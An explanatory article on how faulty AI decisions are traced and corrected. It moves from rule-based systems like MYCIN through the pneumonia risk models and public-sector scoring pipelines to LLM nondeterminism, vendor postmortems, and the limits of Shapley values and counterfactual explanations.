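# Correcting faulty AI decisions: tracing the cause, patching or retraining the model, and deciding who answers

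## From written rules to learned models: what it means to trace and correct a decision

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who do. A system may estimate a patient's risk of dying, flag a benefit claim as suspicious or rank job applicants. When a decision is wrong, someone has to find out what caused it, stop it from happening again, repair the harm and answer for it. Those jobs are often split between an engineer at the developer (the firm that built the system), an official at the deployer (the agency that uses it) and sometimes a judge.

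How hard it is to trace and correct a faulty decision depends a good deal on how the system was made. In a rule-based program, a person has written the conditions for each conclusion, and whoever finds a faulty condition can rewrite it. A learned model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has fitted to past data. It is much less clear how far anyone can correct a learned model in the same way, and this depends on whether the model is a scoring formula with a few dozen inputs or a neural network with billions of weights.

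### The same mistake in a rule, a formula and a network

A medical project from the mid-1990s makes a good comparison because the same mistake appeared in a readable rule, a simple formula and, almost certainly, a neural network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

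Asthmatics with pneumonia have a much higher risk if they are left untreated. But the records correctly showed that they died less often than other people with pneumonia, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that used a prediction based on these records to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

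If the rule program wrongly puts one such patient in the low-risk group, an investigator can print the rules that applied to her, find the one about asthma and delete it. A learning method extracted these rules from data, but they read like rules that a doctor wrote. Logistic regression, which multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the results, had the same fault in a single negative weight for asthma, and changing that weight to zero or a positive value removed the error. With the neural network, the investigator can run the patient through twice, with asthma and without, to see whether the score changes. The investigator can also print every weight, but none of them corresponds to the asthma rule.

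The project team knew of ways to repair the network, and it was the most accurate model they had. On one dataset, its AUC (the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still rejected the network because they worried about errors they had not found. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might wrongly score them as low-risk for the same reason.

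That worry looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, one with a separate risk curve for each input variable and for a few pairs of variables. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana wrote that he believed the old network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, along with one for heart disease. Nobody had known because the rule learner happened not to produce rules about chest pain or heart disease. His belief is plausible, since the patterns were in the data.

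The newer model was about as accurate as the network on these records, so a hospital using these 46 input variables could have had a model that was both accurate and readable. There is so far no equally readable substitute for models that process free text or images.

### Debugging a chain of rules

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford began in 1972, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections using several hundred if-then rules. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which set how much the rule lowered or raised belief in its conclusion. The program used backward chaining, which meant it started from a question, such as which organism caused the infection, looked up the rules that could answer it, and treated each condition in those rules as a further question. When it needed facts about the patient, it printed a question for the doctor.

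A person could also follow the chain from a wrong answer back to its source. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program he wrote for this purpose, and reproduces a complete session. MYCIN had concluded that a patient had a bacterial infection of the blood and listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert said the list should have left out *Pseudomonas* and included *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a form of *Proteus*.

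TEIRESIAS began with the wrong entry and displayed Rule 184, which had produced it. Under that rule, if the category of the organism is unknown and the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The expert accepted the rule but marked its first condition as one that should have failed, because MYCIN should have been able to work out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS then listed the rules that could have reached that category, each with the condition that had blocked it. Rule 116 applies only when the gram stain result is unknown, but the doctor had supplied it. Rule 50 applies only to infections caught in hospital, and this patient had caught hers elsewhere. The expert judged that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied, so a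 rule was missing.

By this point, the expert only had to supply a rule that would identify this patient's organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae. He typed one in English and corrected the program's faulty first translation. TEIRESIAS compared the draft with existing rules on the same subject and suggested adding a condition about how the organism had entered the body. In its final form, Rule 383 gives strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae if the patient has a primary blood infection, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the organism entered through the gut.

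TEIRESIAS then reran the case from the stored answers. MYCIN now had a category, so Rule 184 no longer applied and *Pseudomonas* dropped out of the results. An older rule that needed the category could now run, and it added the two missing organisms. The program filed Rule 383 with its author, the date (18 December 1975), the patient whose case had prompted it and a one-sentence explanation.

The example is tidy because, as Davis explains, he made the bug himself by deleting a rule, and he chose one that would show as many of the program's functions as possible. He thought the method suited a nearly complete rule base, where one or a few rules might be missing, in a field whose principles an expert can put into words. He thought it was a poor fit for speech understanding and scene recognition where they depend on low-level signals, tasks that neural networks later took over. The rerun covered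 only one patient. Davis wrote that working out how a new rule affects the rest of the knowledge base remained a difficult problem, which he had considered only briefly.

### Why editing rules had limits

A new rule can change the effect of Rule 184 without changing its text. Rule 184 applies only when the category is unknown, so any new rule that supplies a category can switch it off, even in patients whom whoever wrote the new rule never considered.

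In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper from the 1980s that was posted online much later, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) distinguish two properties that people had confused. Rules are syntactically modular if one can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if the change also leaves the others valid. A rule that holds without exception, such as one stating that parallel lines never meet, has both properties unless someone adds a rule that contradicts it. A rule with a certainty factor is usually only syntactically modular.

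Their illustration uses two urns, one with a white ball and two black, the other with two white and one black. A person holds one of them, with even odds of it being either, and draws balls without putting them back. If the first two balls are black, the second raises the person's belief that this is the urn with two black balls from two thirds to certainty. If the first ball is white and the second black, the second raises that belief only from one third to one half. A rule that treats a black ball as evidence for that urn therefore can't use one fixed number for the strength of the evidence.

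In their notation, the strength of evidence E for a hypothesis H would have to satisfy

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

whatever other information e the program already has. When several items of evidence bear on one hypothesis, this holds only if they are independent of each other both when H is true and when H is false. Heckerman and Horvitz report that this cannot in general survive more than two competing hypotheses, and a program that chooses among many bacteria is well past that point. So a person who adds a rule to such a system ought, strictly, to reconsider the strengths of its neighbours.

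Many eligibility rules in public administration have no exceptions ("no payment above this income"), and an official who changes one can often foresee the effect. But officials may not correct a faulty rule even when it is easy to read, as it was in Robodebt, Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme.

A rule-based program could also become hard to change as it grew. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used a rule-based program called XCON (R1 in its research version) to check and complete customers' orders. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, puts a typical computer system at about 90 components and dates the program's regular use to January 1980. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. XCON still performed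 satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, add that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let its maintainers specialise.

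Much of this change presumably came from new products rather than faulty rules. Wright and colleagues, who built a similar program at AT&T, saw nearly the same rate of change in some of their products. XCON's history is therefore better evidence of how much work it takes to keep thousands of rules current than of how often rules go wrong. An expert could read any one of the 6,200 rules, but the system as a whole was still not easy to change.

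### How training produces shared weights

Nobody writes the individual parts of a learned model. Training starts from a set of examples, each with its input variables and a known outcome, and from more or less arbitrary weights. The training program computes the model's outputs for some of the examples and measures their error with a formula, the loss. For each weight it then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

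new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Developers choose the training examples, the loss and the structure of the model. Training then adjusts the weights many times, based on those choices.

Logistic regression gives each input variable one weight, so an investigator can at least find the weight for asthma. That weight is not quite a rule, because training sets it jointly with the weights for wheezing, chronic lung disease and every other variable, and it would probably have come out differently without them.

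A neural network puts layers of intermediate units between the inputs and the output. In a small network with one such layer, each unit k multiplies every input variable by a weight w, adds up the results to get a sum z(k), and passes that sum through a curve f. The output score multiplies each unit's result by a further weight v(k) and adds these up. A small change in the asthma variable then moves the score at a rate of

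v(1) × f′(z(1)) × w(1, asthma) + v(2) × f′(z(2)) × w(2, asthma) + …

with one term for every unit, where f′ is the slope of the curve at that point. The effect of asthma lies in the whole sum, so no single weight holds it. And since each z(k) depends on all the patient's other values, the effect varies from patient to patient. Asthma may lower one person's score and raise another's.

Each weight also affects many predictions. The weight v(1) enters the score of every patient, with or without asthma. The pneumonia networks were multitask networks, in which the same intermediate units feed several different predictions, so changing one unit could disturb all of them.

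In larger networks the sharing goes further. A concept often corresponds to a direction across many units (an internal feature) rather than to a single unit, and a network can hold more internal features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units hold three internal features that point 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). If an engineer switches off the first unit to remove A, A vanishes, but a later layer that measures B along B's own direction gets 0.75 instead of 1, and the same happens to C. With thousands of units, the side effects of one such change may be smaller, but they are also harder to find.

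### What "cause" can mean

People who ask what caused a wrong decision may mean the component that produced the output, the training data that produced the component, or the human choice that led to both. In the pneumonia case, the component is the asthma rule, the negative weight or, in the network, a set of weights that nobody identified. The data are hospital records in which asthmatics had received intensive care. The human choice was to predict deaths among patients hospitals had already treated, then use the prediction to decide who should get treatment.

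All of these accounts are true, but they are useful to different people. An engineer who has to stop the error tomorrow needs to know which component produced it. Someone who wants to know which other patients are in danger needs the records, because any group that received unusually good care could be at risk. A court will mostly care about the choice, because that is the only point where a person could have done otherwise.

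Experts wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, without training data, and an investigator who distrusted Rule 383 could look up who wrote it, when, for which patient and why. The weights in a learned model have no such notes. A careful developer can record the data and settings that went into the model, but tracing one weight to particular examples, and from those to somebody's reasons, takes further work and may yield only an estimate.

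### Patch, weight edit and retraining

A patch changes what surrounds the model's weights, for instance by adding a filter, a rule or an instruction, and leaves the weights unchanged. A weight edit makes a small calculated change to chosen weights to alter one behaviour. Retraining changes the weights by training the model further or by training it again from an earlier point.

For the pneumonia models, a patch could be a line of code that refers every asthmatic to a doctor whatever the score. It would protect asthmatics, but if the network had the same fault with pregnant women, it would do nothing for them. Setting the asthma weight in the logistic regression to zero is a weight edit, and about as clean as such edits get. For the network, Caruana and colleagues mention several repairs that would in practice mean retraining, and each has a drawback. Developers could leave asthmatics out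 of the data, but the network would then have no evidence about them. They could drop the asthma variable, but wheezing and chronic lung disease were also among the inputs and may carry much of the same information. Or they could record every asthmatic as having died, to stand in for the intensive care these patients had needed, but the network would then treat needing care and dying as the same thing.

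## Reconstructing the decision and finding the stage that failed

Each repair to the pneumonia models dealt with something the model had learned. But in many wrong decisions the model is not at fault, because it is only one stage in a chain. An agency collects records, a program turns them into input variables (preprocessing), the model computes a score, a threshold turns the score into a flag, and an official usually decides what to do. Ordinary software connects these stages. A fault in any of them can produce the same wrong decision, and retraining the model will not fix a broken database query. So the investigator first reconstructs the decision and then looks for the stage that failed.

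### Keeping the evidence

The evidence has to be saved before anyone repairs or updates anything. It includes the input variables, the exact version of the model, its settings and its output. For a language model, the settings include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) and the rules for choosing words. The investigator also needs the source records as they stood on the day of the decision, the software version, and a note of what the official saw and did. The law requires some developers and deployers to log part of this evidence.

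A reconstruction must use the inputs the model actually received, which may differ from what the database holds now. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that gives calls to its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20, to help staff decide which calls to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a glitch in which live database queries wrongly returned zero for some inputs. Anyone who recalculated a score later would have got the right inputs and seen nothing wrong. The fault shows up only when the stored live values are compared with recalculated ones, and some mismatches are not errors, because the facts of a case change (for example, staff may later decide that a different adult was the perpetrator). The glitch could not be reproduced afterwards, so the researchers could study the faulty scores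 only where the county had kept them.

### Changing one stage at a time

Once the evidence is saved, the investigator reruns the case under the original conditions. If the output is the same, the investigator can change one stage while holding the others fixed and see whether the output changes.

Suppose a fraud model gives a woman's benefit claim a score of 0.74, the threshold is 0.70, and an official suspends her payments. The investigator starts with the source data, checking her recorded wages against her payslips. If an employer reported one month twice, the investigator corrects that and reruns the case. If the records are right, the investigator recalculates each input variable from them and compares the results with what the model received. The investigator then tests the model by running the same inputs through the previous version, the threshold by comparing the same score with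 the previous cut-off, and the software by running the same inputs and weights on a separate installation. Finally, the investigator checks what the official saw on the screen and whether the official had the time and authority to disagree.

Changing a stage in a way that clears the woman does not prove that the stage was faulty. A threshold of 0.75 would clear her too, and so might a slightly lower weight on almost any input. To call a stage faulty, the investigator needs something to check it against, such as a payslip, a written specification or an earlier version that worked.

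The method is much harder to apply when an agency has changed several stages at once. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a British scheme that went wrong even though it matched records rather than using a learned model. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compared child benefit claims with airline data to find people who had moved abroad. The airline data had known weaknesses. It recorded an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure, and people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border looked as if they had never returned.

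In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, and dropped 12% of the matches on that ground before contacting anyone. For the full launch in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each one. The source data were no worse than in the pilot, but the check that had caught many of their errors now came after HMRC had suspended payments.

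The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, estimates that 38% of the matches investigated in this first rollout were ineligible claimants, against 54% in the pilot, but cautions that the figures are hard to compare. HMRC had also extended the search from 12 months of travel to five years, and after complaints it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which it believes explains the difference. Both percentages count people whom the payroll check cleared, so the missing check probably better explains why so many eligible people lost their payments than why the percentage was lower. To separate the effects, HMRC would have to rerun a sample of matches with one change at a time.

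Human sign-off can also hide a fault at an earlier stage. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn away calls with the highest scores for the risk that a child would be removed from home. They investigated 66% of the calls that the tool flagged for this approval, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the call and consult the original records, though a study of past decisions can't test that. Compensating for the tool's errors was good for the children, but it also left fewer bad outcomes that could have revealed the broken inputs.

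### Why a rerun can give a different answer

A logistic regression rerun with its stored inputs and weights should return the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. If it doesn't, something in the pipeline has changed, which gives the investigator a lead. A large language model, however, may give a different answer to the same input even when nothing is broken.

The developer may have updated the model since the decision. Some model names always point to the newest version, so a rerun under the same name may use different weights. The investigator needs the exact version that made the decision, which is available only if the developer kept it.

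Random sampling is another reason. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the answer should be the same every time.

In practice it often isn't, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, explains why. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum:

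(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the batch's size. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities in one user's answer. This usually doesn't affect which token the model picks, but it can when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model writes the rest of its answer from different text.

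Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the operations that add up long lists of numbers with versions that keep the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the lab had not tried hard to make its version fast.

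That fix removes the effect of other users' traffic, but the hardware and software must also stay the same. *Stochastic CHAOS*, a 2026 paper, lists different chips, driver versions and library updates among the things that can alter the numbers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. Each problem in that set counts for more than three points, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about one point. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit almost eliminated the variation.

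One rerun proves little when a system's answers vary between runs. If a wrong answer appears in eight runs out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent reruns is 1 − 0.992ⁿ, and it takes 373 reruns to bring that to 95%. To find out whether changing a stage made a difference, the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare their failure rates.

### When the weights are not at fault

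Even a developer with full access to its own system can take weeks to find the stage that failed. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began to complain that answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, but the repairs fit the explanation because they all changed routing, configuration or code.

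On 5 August, some requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, began going to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing.

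On 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of chip began assigning high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration, and they had added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Engineers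 who change one stage at a time can miss a pair of faults like this, because fixing one may make the output worse.

Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, that the company had deployed mitigations for every cause it had found. Early complaints had looked like the usual variation in user feedback. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

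In spring 2026, complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, were traced to faults at different stages. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a new instruction to keep answers short. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop that earlier tests had missed. They took more than a week to confirm the deletion bug, partly because two unrelated experiments had hidden it. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, adds that staff were using different builds from the public. It also describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 saved session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first.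 The saved files let her do this without access to Anthropic's servers.

Some investigations find no main cause. OpenAI spent a week investigating similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers compared types of hardware, software versions and prompts, and found two extra newline characters in the requests, which were harmless. They found several small faults, including one that made answers switch language in mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no large one. In January 2026 a user, johnzfitch, reported a further software fault in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dating it to a release of 1 October 2025, before OpenAI's inquiry. Such an inquiry can rule out only the stages and versions that the investigators vary.

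### Errors without a broken part

Many wrong decisions come from systems that are working as designed. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and its model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims:

fraudulent claims flagged: 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 1,600

honest claims flagged: 100,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 4,900

The model flags 6,500 claims, of which 4,900, about three quarters, are honest. An investigator who traces one of these 4,900 through the stages will usually find that the records and inputs are correct and that the model is performing as it did in testing. The wrong flags come from the threshold and the rarity of fraud, since there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 16,000 fraudulent claims and 4,000 honest ones, and only one flag in five would be wrong.

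The agency can raise the threshold. If the model then caught 60% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims, it would flag 980 honest claims instead of 4,900, but it would miss 800 fraudulent ones instead of 400. This trade-off is a policy choice, and retraining on the same data may not do much to avoid it. The agency also decides what happens after a flag. In HMRC's pilot, 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, so many eligible people temporarily lost their payments even when the scheme ran as planned. Since March 2026, HMRC has given people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends anything, so a wrong flag does much less harm.

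A systematic fault keeps hitting the same kind of case for a reason that someone can find and remove. One sign of it is an error rate well above what testing predicted. Among 1,000 honest claims from one local office, the model should wrongly flag about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the errors are independent. If it flags 120, chance is a very poor explanation, and the investigator should put some of those claims through the stages. (With hundreds of offices to compare, one or two will look odd by luck, so a smaller excess needs confirming on new cases.)

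However, a system with a normal overall error rate can still be faulty. The pneumonia models scored well in testing despite the asthma error, and a 5% error rate could include every honest claim from some small group. The investigator has to check which cases the system gets wrong, as well as how many.

| Symptom | Likely stage | Test that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs disagree with the person's documents | Source data or preprocessing | Recalculate the inputs from the stored records. If they match what the model received, the records are wrong |
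| The same request gets different answers | Random sampling or batch effects | Set the temperature to zero, then hold the batch size fixed, with many runs each time |
| Answers get worse from a certain date, or only for some users | Software, settings or a model update | Undo that period's changes one at a time and compare failure rates by server and version |
| Correct inputs give the same wrong score on every installation | Model | Run the same inputs through an earlier version or a separately trained model |
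| Wrong flags occur at the tested rate, with no pattern | Threshold and rarity of fraud | Recount right and wrong flags at other thresholds |
| Wrong flags cluster in one group | Preprocessing or model | Recalculate that group's inputs. If they were correct, examine the model |
| The score was reasonable but the decision was not | Human sign-off | Give the same file to other officials, with and without the score |

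## Finding which inputs drove the decision

Once the tests point to the model as the cause, the investigator needs to know which input variables raised or lowered the score, and by how much. Many scoring models in public administration use a table of facts about each person, and for some of these models the investigator can determine each variable's effect exactly.

### Three kinds of scoring model

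A linear score is the kind of weighted sum that logistic regression uses. Suppose an agency uses this invented formula to decide which benefit claims to check for fraud:

score = 2 × late forms + 1 × changes of address − 1 × years in current job

A simple scoring model might add 2 points for each late form and 1 for each change of address, and subtract 1 for each year in the current job. A claimant with three late forms, two changes of address and one year in her job scores 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, and the investigator can see how many points each input contributed. Logistic regression converts a sum like this into a probability, but the sum is just as easy to read.

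A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the claimant had more than two late forms. Each answer leads to another question or to a final score. The investigator can print the claimant's path through the tree, which fully accounts for her score. Some questions on the path may have made no difference because both answers lead to the same score. Printing the neighbouring branches too helps the investigator identify those questions.

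Boosted trees add up the scores from many small trees, often hundreds, each trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. The investigator can still print every path, and the total is exact. But late forms may add points in some trees and subtract them in others, depending on the claimant's other answers, and nobody can follow several hundred paths at once. Developers accept this because boosted trees are accurate. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they generally do better than deep neural networks on data in tables.

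### Shapley values

When a model is too complicated to read, investigators often calculate an attribution for each input variable, a number that measures how much it contributed to the decision. The best-known attributions, Shapley values, come from a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method treats the input variables as the members and divides among them the difference between this person's score and the average score.

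In the example, suppose the average claimant has one late form, two changes of address and three years in the job. The average score is then 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the claimant is 6 points above it. In a linear model, each variable's contribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average:

late forms: 2 × (3 − 1) = 4

changes of address: 1 × (2 − 2) = 0

years in current job: −1 × (1 − 3) = 2

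The contributions add up to 6. Changes of address contributed nothing because she has moved twice, the same as the average claimant. Years in the job have a negative weight but made a positive contribution because she has been in her job for less time than most people.

In other models, the effect of one variable can depend on the rest. Shapley's solution is to add the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and to average the change that each one makes. Let v(S) be the average score when the variables in a set S have the claimant's values and the software fills in the others from other people's records. With n variables, the contribution of variable j is

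φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j, and the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before j.

Suppose a decision tree adds 10 points only for people who have both a late form and a recent move, and the investigator compares a claimant who has both with someone who has neither. If the investigator adds the late form first, the score doesn't change, and adding the move then raises it by 10. In the other order, the late form raises it by 10. Averaging the two orders credits each input with 5 points, although removing either one would lower the claimant's score by 10.

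For a given v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties that their supporters consider essential, including that the contributions add up to the difference being explained. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives this result and adds that exact values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method is fast for every model. For n variables, the formula covers 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a million for 20 variables, so software often has to approximate.

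### Two inputs with the same information

Now suppose the agency stores the number of late forms in two columns that always match. Any two weights that add up to 2 will give every claimant the same score as before, but they divide the credit for her 4 points differently:

| Weight on column A | Weight on column B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
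| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 | 8 | −4 |

The scores of real claimants aren't enough to tell which row describes the agency's model. An investigator who has the weights can tell, but the credit each column gets still depends on how the software fills in missing values. Suppose the weights are 2 for A and 0 for B. If the software fills in each column separately, A gets 4 points and B gets none. If it uses only combinations that occur in the data, knowing B is as good as knowing A, so each gets 2 points, even though B has no effect on the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree in general only when the input variables are independent.

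Exact copies are easy to remove, but many variables overlap only partly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports that in 68% of 77 public datasets, the ranking of the most important variables was unstable when the model was retrained with a different random seed. In a credit model, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio could swap places at the top. These rankings cover a whole dataset rather than one decision, and the model under investigation has only one set of weights, so the finding matters more after a repair, when a variable may drop in the retrained model's ranking by chance.

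The inputs that get credit for a decision also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same yes-or-no predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the Shapley rankings had a correlation below 0.5. For one defendant whom both models rated high-risk, prior convictions got the most credit in boosted trees, while age got the most in logistic regression. Some disagreement is expected, because models that agree on yes or no can still have quite different scores. The paper is also a single-author preprint. Both attributions may be correct for their own models, but they don't show whether age or prior convictions make people reoffend.

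### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "with this income you would have passed". In the usual definition, which Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, set out, it is the smallest such change:

minimise the size of the change r, subject to decision(x + r) ≠ decision(x)

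where x stands for the person's input variables. An official can check the answer by running the model again, and the person doesn't need to understand the model.

Suppose the agency flags scores of 7 or more. The claimant would not have been flagged if she had filed one fewer form late, moved one less time or spent one more year in her job. These changes are equally small, so the agency could cite any of them in its letter. It might tell her that she would have passed if she had moved one less time, although moving contributed nothing to the gap between her score and the average. If the agency had recorded two of her late forms by mistake, that statement would still be true, but the mistake would have caused the flag.

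Which change counts as smallest also depends on the units. A change of 500 in annual income looks enormous beside one change of address, unless the developer first puts both on a common scale. Günther and colleagues add that practical software doesn't usually find the smallest change, because it stops at the first nearby case it finds with a different outcome. A counterfactual is a poor guide to what went wrong, but it can still help someone decide what to do next, provided the change is possible and the agency keeps the same model.

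### How reliable are the methods?

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same decision and get different answers. Of the 25 interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 had run into this. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven variables for each of 4,937 US criminal defendants and a label based on a commercial score for reoffending risk. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen practitioners. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

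Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the benefit example, a slope-based method correctly gives years in the job −1, because another year would lower the score. The Shapley value of +2 is also correct, because her short time in the job put her score above the average. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the COMPAS data, plain slopes agreed closely with smoothed slopes but disagreed with methods that account for the size of the input. Sarpong and Commey likewise trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see.

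It becomes a problem when someone uses an attribution to predict what the model would do with a different input. Suppose a score depends only on age and is high for the youngest and oldest people. A 20-year-old whose score is 3 points above average gets a contribution of +3 for age, but a slightly older person would score lower. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the difference from a baseline and which, when a model is a sum of separate functions, treat each variable on its own. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference case, both qualify. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether raising a variable would raise the score. If the model could be any of a fairly rich class, then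 in the worst case

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Guessing at random gives a total of exactly 1. The proof works because, for any attribution and any behaviour close to the person's values, one can construct a model that has both. The construction changes the model only far away from the person, where it affects the average.

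A worst case might never occur in practice, so the researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 cases per network. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they also did no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and the experiments didn't include boosted trees.

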